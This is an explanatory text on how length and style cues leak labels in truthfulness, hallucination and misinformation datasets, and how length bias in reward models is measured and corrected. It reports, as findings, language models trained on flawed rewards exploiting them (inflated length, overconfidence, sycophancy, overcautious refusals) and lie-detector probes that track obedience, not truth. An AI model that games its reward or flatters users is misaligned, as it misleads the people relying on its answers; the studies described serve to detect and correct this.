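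The later steps could make the problem worse. The edits change only short flagged passages, so a long explanation stays long in every version. Length would therefore predict the label equally well in all of them, and the penalty would not train the evaluator to stop using it.

The resulting error could be substantial. A 30-word gap of this kind supplies about 0.11 units of information about a yes-or-no label on RORA's scale, while the relevant facts in StrategyQA scored 0.115. A dataset with no useful explanations could thus score about as well as one with the right facts, purely because of the length of its texts.

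### Checks aimed at length

The simplest check is to compare a *length-only baseline* with a classifier that reads the whole explanation. This shows how much of the explanation-only score could be due to length.

The baseline should allow for a curved relationship between explanation length and label. If false claims had both the shortest and the longest explanations, with true claims in between, a single threshold would do poorly and the AUC of word count could be 0.5. Dividing the lengths into ranges and estimating the share of false claims in each would reveal the pattern. This matters for e-SNLI because workers had to justify every new part of an entailed hypothesis but only one element of a neutral or contradictory one. They also had an incentive to be brief, so explanations for the three labels may differ in length in ways that are hard to predict.

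A veracity model that beats a length-only baseline by a few points may still be using length. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that locate errors in the work of AI agents, recommends reporting gains (examples only the model gets right) separately from losses (examples only the baseline gets right). A 5-point lead could come from gains on 5% of examples and no losses, or from gains on 25% and losses on 20%. In the second case, the model is clearly not just following length.

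Another check is to compare results within length bands, as with the fifths of RAGTruth. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, the detectors had to spot details that an AI agent had invented in a tool call, such as a flight date the user never gave. The share of faulty calls rose from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest, so predicting faults from the quarter alone would give an AUC of about 0.59. The Latent Critic's AUC was far higher within every quarter, so length explains little of its performance.

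The same study also checked whether length predicts the detectors' mistakes. The external judge's errors had a correlation of 0.173 with the length of the tool call's arguments, while no feature the researchers examined had a correlation above 0.091 with the Latent Critic's errors. Both correlations are small, and 0.173 corresponds to only 3% of the variance. The check is still useful because a detector with a high overall AUC can make errors that depend on length.

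The length bands need to be narrow enough that length predicts little within them, which can be checked by running the length-only baseline inside each band. If its AUC is near 0.5, length can't explain much of another model's performance in that band. Splitting RAGTruth into five bands removed most, but not all, of length's predictive power.

*Partial correlation* avoids the need for bands. Gabriel and Wang (2026) used it in *The First Token Knows* to test a detector based on a model's confidence in the first meaningful token of its answer. The detector takes little compute because it needs only one answer per question. Its average AUC was 0.820, slightly higher than the 0.793 of a method that compares the meanings of eleven answers. But wrong answers tend to be longer, so the detector might just have been measuring length.

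Gabriel and Wang calculated the correlation between confidence and length after removing the linear effect of correctness from both. If *r* stands for an ordinary correlation and *c*, *l* and *t* for confidence, length and correctness, the formula is

*r*(*c*, *l* | *t*) = [*r*(*c*, *l*) − *r*(*c*, *t*) *r*(*l*, *t*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*c*, *t*)²)(1 − *r*(*l*, *t*)²)]

For example, suppose that confidence has a correlation of −0.25 with length and 0.5 with correctness, and that length has a correlation of −0.3 with correctness. The partial correlation between confidence and length, controlling for correctness, is then −0.12, about half the original correlation.

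On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, and the results for the other two models were similar. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18 for Llama and from −0.25 to −0.17 for Mistral 7B. Among equally correct answers, these two models' confidence was still somewhat lower for the longer ones. Gabriel and Wang list this as a limitation, but a correlation of −0.18 is far too weak for the detector to be measuring little besides length.

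A developer who wants to know whether length accounts for a detector's success can test this more directly by measuring the correlation between confidence and correctness with length held constant. In the example above, it is 0.46, only slightly below the original 0.5. Both versions assume linear relationships and accurate labels. If the judge that decides which answers are correct is biased against long answers, controlling for its verdicts will also remove some of the length bias that the test is supposed to find.

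Finally, a *permutation test* shows whether a leak is larger than chance would produce. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the audit, and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong as the real one. For paired answers, the shuffling should swap labels only within a pair, which allows 16 arrangements for four pairs. Shuffling all eight labels freely allows 70, but 54 of them give some question two correct answers or none, which never happens in the real data.

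Namjoo and colleagues used 10,000 such swaps to test a subset of TruthfulQA from which they had removed the leakiest pairs. Their six features had an AUC of 0.528 on this subset, and about 480 of the swaps gave an AUC at least as high. The p-value was therefore 0.048, which means the leak was barely detectable. A p-value doesn't measure the size of a leak, because even a trivial leak will be significant in a large enough dataset. Namjoo and colleagues therefore also give a 95% confidence interval for the AUC, 0.503 to 0.557, obtained by resampling whole pairs.

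A permutation test on e-SNLI should likewise shuffle labels only among explanations that share a photo caption. Otherwise, captions with unusually long explanations could distort the result.

### A low score is not a clean bill of health

Checks that use only the explanation miss leaks that depend on the explanation and the claim together, and even length can leak the label this way. Suppose explanations are always five words longer than the claim when it is true and five words shorter when it is false. If the claims vary widely in length, the explanation's word count alone will reveal very little about the label, but a model given both texts can predict every label by comparing their lengths.

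Feng and colleagues found a leak of this general kind in SNLI. Their classifier labeled 70.1% of the test pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it reached 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that had seemed impossible without the premise. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because people in SNLI's captions who face a camera are usually smiling. A boy can cry in front of a camera, so the pattern is a shortcut, and it shows up only when the premise and hypothesis are considered together.

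Developers who use partial-input baselines to clean a dataset face the same difficulty. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of such baselines and other simple classifiers. BERT, which saw the full input, soon solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering may produce data just hard enough to fool the classifiers used as filters. Namjoo and colleagues similarly warn that a low AUC in their own audit shows only that their six features detect little leakage in the answers alone.

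## Do trained models use these cues?

A leak in a dataset shows only that a model could learn the cue. Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset rarely shows whether the model did learn it, because those examples contain the same leak. A classifier that uses the facts and one that counts negations could get the same score on TruthfulQA. Their scores would differ only on examples where the negations were missing or appeared in the false answers.

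*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the truth fully determines the answer that a model's instructions prescribe. A probe trained on such data may learn to detect either the truth or the prescribed answer, and validation on similar data cannot show which. The probe can then fail on other data, even if another linear probe could still read the truth from the activations.

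Reversing a cue gives clearer evidence that a model relies on it than removing it does. If accuracy drops when the cue is removed, the model may have relied on it, or the new examples may be harder. When the cue is reversed, random guessing would still get about half of all pairs right, so a score far below half means the model is using something that favors the wrong answer.

### True answers that look false

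Namjoo and colleagues ran a reversal test for TruthfulQA. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer, and swap the styles that true and false answers usually have. The true answers are plain assertions of 7 to 10 words, with no negations or hedges. The false answers are 13 to 18 words long, open with a negation, and contain two or three negations and one hedge. 131 pairs remained after a second model and the researchers checked them.

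One question is whether juice cleanses can detox your body. The true answer is that healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously. The false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", where the negative word "Nothing" helps assert the myth instead of denying it.

For comparison, the researchers made 131 "natural" pairs of answers to open-ended factual questions on subjects such as anatomy and history. They prompted the model to write these naturally and not to think about length, hedging or negation.

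The researchers then tested nine classifiers. Each is a logistic regression on the frozen representations of an existing model, which are the numbers the model computes for a text without any further training. They trained each classifier on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs, on random subsets of 476 pairs, and on a cleaned subset of the 476 pairs left after removing those that leaked most.

| Model supplying the representations | Reversed: all pairs | Reversed: random subsets | Reversed: cleaned subset | Natural: all pairs | Natural: cleaned subset |
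|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 67.9% | 60.3% |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
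| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 44.4% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |

*Share of pairs in which the classifier chose the true answer, by test set and training data, from Namjoo and colleagues. Guessing scores 50%.*

When trained on all of TruthfulQA, the Llama classifier chose the true answer in only 35 of the 131 reversed pairs. Guessing would get about 65 right, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the classifier did at least as well as guessing when style didn't determine its choice, then style determined its choice in at least 47% of the pairs. BGE-large also scored clearly below chance, but several other classifiers scored above chance, so models vary a good deal in how much they rely on the cues.

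Training on the cleaned subset raised accuracy on the reversed pairs for eight of the nine classifiers, and the increase was statistically significant for five. Average accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. The smaller training set can't explain the improvement, since classifiers trained on random subsets of the same size averaged only 43%. Llama and BGE-large still scored slightly below 50%, so cleaning seems to have removed a misleading cue without teaching these two classifiers to tell true from false.

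The test is sensitive because it exaggerates the cues. In the reversed pairs, the false answer has at least two negations and the true one has none, a much larger gap than in TruthfulQA. Even a slight preference for negations could decide every reversed pair. This is probably why the classifier that uses only the six surface features got all 131 pairs wrong, even after training on the cleaned subset, where those features barely predict the label. The results are good evidence that some classifiers rely on style, but this reliance would cause fewer errors on ordinary text than it does here.

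Some of the false answers are also convoluted. An automatic check of 111 of the pairs flagged 40 because the restyled false answer no longer made quite the same claim as the plain version. The researchers kept the flagged pairs after verifying that their labels were correct. Confusing sentences might push a classifier's score toward 50%, but they wouldn't easily explain a score of 27%, or why the same classifier did better on the same sentences after different training.

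None of the nine classifiers changed significantly on the natural pairs. Their average fell from 63% to 61%, about the same as with the random subsets, so cleaning seems to have done little harm beyond shrinking the training set. But with only 131 pairs, the test could easily miss a change of several points in any one classifier.

The natural pairs also have surface cues. The classifier that uses only surface features scored 59.5% on them after training on all of TruthfulQA and 67.9% after training on the cleaned subset. None of the nine other classifiers trained on that subset scored as high, so their scores of around 60% don't establish that they had learned to recognize true answers.

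All nine are also linear classifiers trained on at most 1,580 short answers. Many probes and low-compute detectors work this way, but the results don't show how a frontier model behaves when asked a question.

### Misinformation detectors with a perfect cue

Wan and colleagues tested detectors that are fully exposed to a shortcut, in part by reversing cues that were already in the data. When they reversed sentiment, a detector based on DeBERTa was 31.0% accurate on Pheme, a dataset of rumors, compared with 89.7% when it trained on a random sample of the same size. On AntiVax, a dataset about vaccines, its accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 96.1%. Some of the test sets seem to contain only a few dozen texts, so individual results are noisy.

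In the other part, a language model rewrote both real news and misinformation to add a cue, such as a formal or informal tone. In the training data, one tone went with real news and the other with misinformation, and the test data reversed the pairing. Human annotators' judgments of whether the rewritten texts were real or false matched the original labels 91.2% of the time, so rewriting mostly preserved the labels.

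The five trained detectors averaged 77% to 80% across 16 datasets without the added cues, but only 6.7% to 14.9% when the tone was reversed. The three that used methods designed to reduce bias also failed. Training on texts with added sentiment made a detector better at classifying sentiment in unrelated data.

These scores are so low partly because the cue perfectly predicted the label during training, so a detector that learned tone fitted the training data as well as one that learned truth. Few real leaks are this strong, though the length gap in HaluEval's question-answering data comes close.

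The cue also has to be easy to detect. When Wan and colleagues asked the language model to write like a young or old person, or like a man or woman, the detectors' accuracy fell by only a few points. Human annotators could rarely tell which kind of author the model was imitating, so the detectors probably had little to learn.

In their remedy, a language model rewrites every text before both training and testing. One version paraphrases the text, another summarizes it, and a third gives it a neutral style. The table shows the results for the BERT-based detector, which averaged 78.1% without added cues.

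| Added cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

*Average accuracy on 16 datasets with the cue reversed, from Wan and colleagues.*

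The best version of the remedy recovered about 79% of the accuracy lost to word-choice cues, but only 45% of that lost to sentiment cues. Even after the language model rewrote every text to make its sentiment neutral, the detector's accuracy was 34.9%, well below chance, so enough of the cue must have remained to skew its predictions. The remedy also lowered accuracy by two to four points when the added cue was weak. Wan and colleagues suggest that rewriting may sometimes change whether a text is true.

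### Probes on internal activations

The activations that probes use also encode the words of the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a classifier that used only the words in each response. The word classifier had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.97, and the probes' AUCs were only 0.01 to 0.08 higher. Words alone could therefore account for most of the probes' performance, though the similar scores don't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

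*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found a similar problem in hallucination detection. It tested 22 methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer. Methods that could exploit this had AUCs of 0.85 to 1.00, but fell to near chance without it. On HaluEval, a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers reached 0.98.

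Two supervised probes still reached an AUC of about 0.91 on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as genuine detection because their baseline, which measures similarity of wording, was at chance there. But Namjoo and colleagues found that most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval's question-answering data, where length predicts the label almost perfectly. The wording baseline could miss differences in length, so the probes may have learned length. Comparing them with a length-only baseline would be a simple check.

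On RAGTruth, all 22 methods had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57. A lack of training data is a more likely reason than probes detecting nothing once the cues are gone. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 of RAGTruth's responses, 400 for training and 100 for testing. One of their probes had 49,164 input features, so it could easily have memorized its training examples.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a probe on the activations of a separate "observer" model, which reads the documents, question and finished response. The training data was 15,090 RAGTruth responses, each reduced to 512 features. The AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observers.

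Length can't explain most of the probes' performance. It had an AUC of 0.712 on question answering, but only 0.515 on summaries and 0.482 on texts written from structured data, both near the 0.5 expected by chance. The probes reached 0.770 to 0.838 on the summaries and 0.861 to 0.880 on the texts from structured data.

The writing style of the source model is a more serious confound. Six models wrote the responses in RAGTruth. Two hallucinated in about 10% of theirs, so the other four must have averaged about 47%, given the overall rate of 34.9%. Predicting hallucination only from whether a response came from one of the two more reliable models would give an AUC of about 0.68. Rathmayr and colleagues checked for this confound by leaving a model out of the training data, which they estimate lowers the probe's AUC by about 0.02. The probe therefore doesn't depend much on having seen a particular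 model's style, though it could still use stylistic features that the less reliable models share.

Another way to control for length is to match it in the test data. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does this when testing measures of a model's uncertainty, by selecting hallucinated and correct answers from the same length ranges. After matching, length alone predicted hallucination with AUCs between 0.500 and 0.530 across eight combinations of model and dataset. Any detector that does much better on such data must be using something other than length, though it could still be using another feature of style.

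### Truth against compliance

The clearest reversal tests for probes involve cues other than length and style. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. They suspected that some of these probes detect whether a model is following instructions, because models usually learn to be honest and obedient at the same time.

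One test separates correctness from instruction-following by asking simple questions that require the answer in a particular format. For example, it asks "What is 7+6?" and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. With Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly rated the wrong answers as more truthful. The one exception had an AUC of 0.956, but it ranked false answers above true ones in other tests.

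In a second experiment, the researchers had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well, but the system prompt alone also revealed the label. When the researchers removed this cue by putting both answers under the character's prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438. Two others hardly changed, so the original AUC did not show which probes depended on the cue.

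von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that truth and obedience conflicted. It scored 1.000 on the format test and 0.976 on the characters' answers. The first score is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break that link. The second is more impressive, since the probe had not trained on such characters.

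A probe can pass several reversal tests and still rely on a confound. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for specific confounds, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. It must have relied on something that none of the three tests had isolated. Length and style could also still be confounds for the new probe, since none of the tests reversed them.

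### Steering vectors from flawed data

Surface features can also become part of steering vectors, which researchers calculate from the average difference in activations between texts with and without a trait.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive this method is to bad data. They studied six behaviors, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, rather than the contrast between true and false texts. For each behavior, they corrupted a growing share of 800 training pairs. Steering mostly kept working with up to 10–20% of the pairs corrupted, and often deteriorated beyond that.

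The type of corruption mattered. If a share ε of the pairs have their labels swapped, the expected steering vector is

(1 − ε)*v* − ε*v* = (1 − 2ε)*v*

where *v* is the vector from clean data. With 20% of labels swapped, the vector keeps its direction but has only 60% of its original length, which a developer can correct by scaling it up. If the corrupted pairs instead consistently represent another behavior with vector *u*, the result is (1 − ε)*v* + ε*u*, which points in a different direction. In many of these experiments, steering toward the intended behavior also induced the other one. Anderson and colleagues warn that such a side effect may go unnoticed if the intended behavior still appears.

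A style leak in truthfulness data would resemble the second case. For example, a "truth" vector computed from TruthfulQA's answers would probably include some of negation's effect on the activations. A developer who checked only whether steering made answers more accurate might not notice that it also made them use more negation.

Anderson and colleagues could often limit the damage by replacing the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to unusual examples. This is less likely to help with a style leak, because if most true texts are slightly longer than the false ones, the longer texts aren't unusual and the difference in length remains in the average.

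### Models that only receive a prompt

The evidence that models rely on these cues comes mainly from models trained on data that contains them, and models that are only prompted seem much less affected. Wan and colleagues also tested Mistral and Llama 3 without training them on the misinformation datasets, and reversing the cues changed their accuracy by at most about six points. However, these models scored only 53.9% and 58.8% on the original texts, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They also weren't trained on the misleading pairing of cue and label, so they might still learn to rely on the cue if they were.

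TruthfulQA's developers likewise concluded that models probably hadn't exploited the old multiple-choice format. They compared it with the binary version to check for tricks such as choosing the odd one out, and still recommended the binary version because future models might use those tricks. The comparison didn't address negation or length, so it doesn't rule out reliance on style.

A model that doesn't normally use a cue can start to rely on it after fine-tuning, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did with the placeholders in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. A developer who fine-tunes a capable model on explanations that leak the label therefore can't assume it will keep judging claims as it did before.

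## What does length bias in reward models show?

Developers have tried for several years to stop reward models from favoring long responses, and their attempts show what can happen after someone finds a leak and corrects for it.

A reward model learns from preference pairs. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater would choose the first. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, give the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

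*P*(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The loss for each pair is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. If the two scores are equal, *P* is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, *P* is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

Suppose raters chose the longer response in 65% of pairs, and a model's only input is which response is longer. The model can learn only a bonus *b* for the longer response. Its average loss is −0.65 log σ(*b*) − 0.35 log σ(−*b*), which is lowest when σ(*b*) = 0.65. The model therefore learns *b* = ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 and predicts 65% of the choices correctly.

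That bonus can have a large effect when developers use the reward model to train another model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual formula for the result of such training, which multiplies the probability of each response by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales the probabilities. The constant β controls how close the trained model must stay to the original. If the original wrote long and short responses equally often, nothing else affected their scores, and β were 0.1, the bonus would raise the odds of a long response about 490-fold. The trained model would then write long responses 99.8% of the time, even though raters chose the longer response 65% of the time.

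Real preference data favor longer responses less strongly. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that a rule favoring the longer response matches about 57% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, two collections of human ratings. By the same calculation, a model would still write the long response about 95% of the time.

We can't tell from the 65% figure whether raters chose the longer response because they like length itself or because the better answers tend to be longer. Even if raters ignored length and always chose the better answer, a model that couldn't judge quality would still learn a length bonus of 0.62, though a model that could judge quality would not need one.

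### Attempts to remove the bonus

According to Lamparth and colleagues, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) showed that long responses are overrepresented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, and that language models trained on such preferences learn to write longer responses. *ODIN* (2024) proposed a reward model with two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to. Developers discard the first output after training. This method reduced the remaining output's correlation with length to nearly zero on held-out data, with little loss of accuracy in predicting preferences.

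Other researchers have had less success with ODIN. In one re-test, a language model judge preferred the ODIN-trained model's responses in 28% of comparisons and the uncorrected model's in 31%. The ODIN responses were shorter (206 tokens versus 261), while the original study compared responses of equal length.

Newer reward models still have length biases, but some now favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, the study paired a wrong answer (184 words on average) with a correct one of similar length (171 words), then with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

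The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, performed at chance in the first comparison but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this bias, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy.

A model can penalize wordiness on one test and appear to reward it on another. One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, did worse on wordy correct answers, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models. A positive correlation alone doesn't show that a model rewards padding, because the longer responses may have been better or may have answered prompts that tend to receive higher scores.

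Fein and colleagues corrected the models without retraining them. They calculated a "length direction" **p** in the same way as a steering vector, from wordy and concise correct answers. For any new response with activations **h**, they then removed the component in that direction:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

This reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length on RewardBench2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

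Li and colleagues instead change the training. They argue that most earlier methods remove only linear correlations, so a reward model could still score medium-length responses above both short and long ones. Their method uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, whether or not the relationship is linear. They train a second network to predict the unwanted feature, such as relative length, from the reward model's activations, and penalize the reward model when the predictions are accurate. They report that this reduced biases toward length, formatting and sycophancy, and improved the language models they trained with the corrected rewards.

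Removing all information about length reduces accuracy if length and quality are related. Suppose that the better response is the longer one in 65% of pairs. A model whose choices were unrelated to length would choose the shorter response half the time, so it would get at least 15% of pairs wrong even if it could judge quality perfectly. In practice, developers set the strength of the penalty and can stop well short of this extreme.

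### Longer steps in mathematical reasoning

The closest case to judging explanations is *process reward models*, which score each step of a mathematical solution by how likely it is to be correct. Their training labels mark steps as right or wrong, so they learn to predict correctness rather than preference.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened steps without changing their content, either by repeating the text or by using a language model, DeepSeek, to reword it at greater length. The longer versions consistently received higher scores. This is better evidence of bias than a correlation between length and score, because repeating a step does not make it more likely to be correct.

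Their correction adds a second network, the "bias estimator". Random noise scrambles its input so that it has trouble reading the content, and training pushes its output to correlate with length. Training also penalizes the main model for any correlation between its scores and length. The corrected score is

*r*\* = *rs* − *cs* − *αℓ* = (*r* − *c*)*s* − *αℓ*

where *r* is the original score, *s* is the bias estimate on a scale from 0 to 1, *ℓ* is the number of tokens, and *c* and *α* are settings that the developer chooses.

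The second form of the equation shows that the effect of the correction depends on *r*, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as subtracting the part of the score that comes from length. Suppose *s* rises with length. With *c* = 1.1, a value that generally worked well, the correction penalizes length four times as heavily for a step that scores 0.3 as for one that scores 0.9. With *c* = 0.7, which worked best for solutions from one of the language models, the first term rewards length in any step that scores above 0.7.

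The researchers used the corrected model to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. With solutions from Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 71.0% to 73.8% on the easier GSM-Plus. With solutions from two weaker models, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.9 points. A simple length penalty made almost no difference to accuracy on Llama's solutions. A method designed for ordinary reward models, which estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it, lowered accuracy to 39.0% on MATH500 and 69.6% on GSM-Plus.

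The average length of the chosen MATH500 solutions also fell, from 556 to 313 tokens. The test exaggerates this drop because eight of the 16 solutions were lengthened copies of the other eight, and choosing an original over its copy shortens the result without making it more accurate. The gain in accuracy is more informative, since it must come mainly from better choices between different solutions.

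Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. When *α* was 1,000 times its best value, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 38.8%, compared with 44.8% without correction. At that setting, ten extra tokens outweigh the entire range of the original score, so length almost entirely determines which response is chosen.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what a length penalty does to the model being trained. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. From each score they subtracted a penalty:

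corrected score = original score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They ran the training four times each with λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
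| Correct answers abandoned after a challenge | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

*Effects of a length penalty during training, from Lamparth and colleagues.*

The penalty shortened the responses without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average confidence in its TriviaQA answers rose from 80% to 84%, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were correct. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

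Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the fall. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. Most of that uncertainty must come from differences between the four runs, since each trained model answered 1,000 questions, which would give a margin of error of only about three points.

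Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They argue that reward models favor confident language and that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, so training with the penalty pushes the model toward confidence instead of length. Fein and colleagues provide some evidence that reward models favor confidence. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%.

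This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which was much larger. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, with 15 points due to lower accuracy and four to higher confidence. The researchers didn't check whether confidence affected the reward model's scores more in the new responses, or whether the penalized model refused more questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a length penalty can damage accuracy, but weaker evidence that a shift toward confidence caused the damage.

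It is also hard to predict which other behavior will change. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the writer's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. Reddit users had judged all the writers to be at fault. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, although the shorter endorsements suggest that a length penalty might increase it. In another group's experiment with a similar penalty, the main problem was overcautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence.

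The reward model had other flaws that training could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that edited responses without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger language model's judgments. The reward model favored 10 of 17 suspicious features that the stronger model rated unfavorably, including invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. Correcting for length does not address these features, which matter more for truthfulness than length does.

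### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Training with a corrected reward model changes which responses the language model writes, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of older responses can't show what will happen with the new ones. Length may be strongly related to confidence in the new responses even if the two are unrelated in the test set.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simplified example. Each response has a length, a true quality, and a level of some other irrelevant feature, such as confidence. In the test set, all three are independent and vary by the same amount. The original reward model adds the three together, and the correction removes length from the sum.

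The same reward model is then used to train four language models, which differ only in how length relates to the other two features in their writing. Rewarding length also raises any feature that tends to accompany it, so removing the reward for length removes that increase. If ρ is the correlation between length and another feature, this correction changes the feature's average by −ρ/β. The table shows the results for β = 1.

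| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

*Four results of the same correction, adapted from the proof by Lamparth and colleagues.*

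The test set, the reward model and the correction are identical in all four cases, so any test on that set gives the same result in each case, even if the tester knows the exact quality of every response. Adding examples or measuring more features wouldn't distinguish the cases either, as long as the responses came from the same fixed source.

The word "substitution" is slightly misleading here because it covers any change in the other feature when quality doesn't improve, including the fall in confidence in the third row. The proof doesn't depend on the direction of that change. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the rest of the argument would be the same.

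A second proof shows that developers can distinguish the outcomes if they compare responses from language models trained with and without the correction, measuring both true quality and the other irrelevant features. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which are based on these measurements. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run, or a test that needs less compute, in which the reward model selects the best of many responses. They advise repeating the test with at least two different language models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Even then, the bias could move to a feature that nobody measured.

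Fixed test sets can still be useful guides, even though the first proof rules out a guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models that compared accuracy on a fixed benchmark with the quality of the responses each model led to. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward models selected among existing responses and 0.61 when they guided reinforcement learning. A developer could reasonably use a fixed test to discard bad reward models, then test the rest on new responses.

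### The published corrections, re-tested

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections. Fein and colleagues' method removes the length direction from a model's activations. The other, *post-hoc calibration*, fits a smooth curve to scores against length, then subtracts it from the scores. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 responses to prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests.

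When the responses to all prompts were pooled, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model is used to compare responses to the same prompt, and there the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

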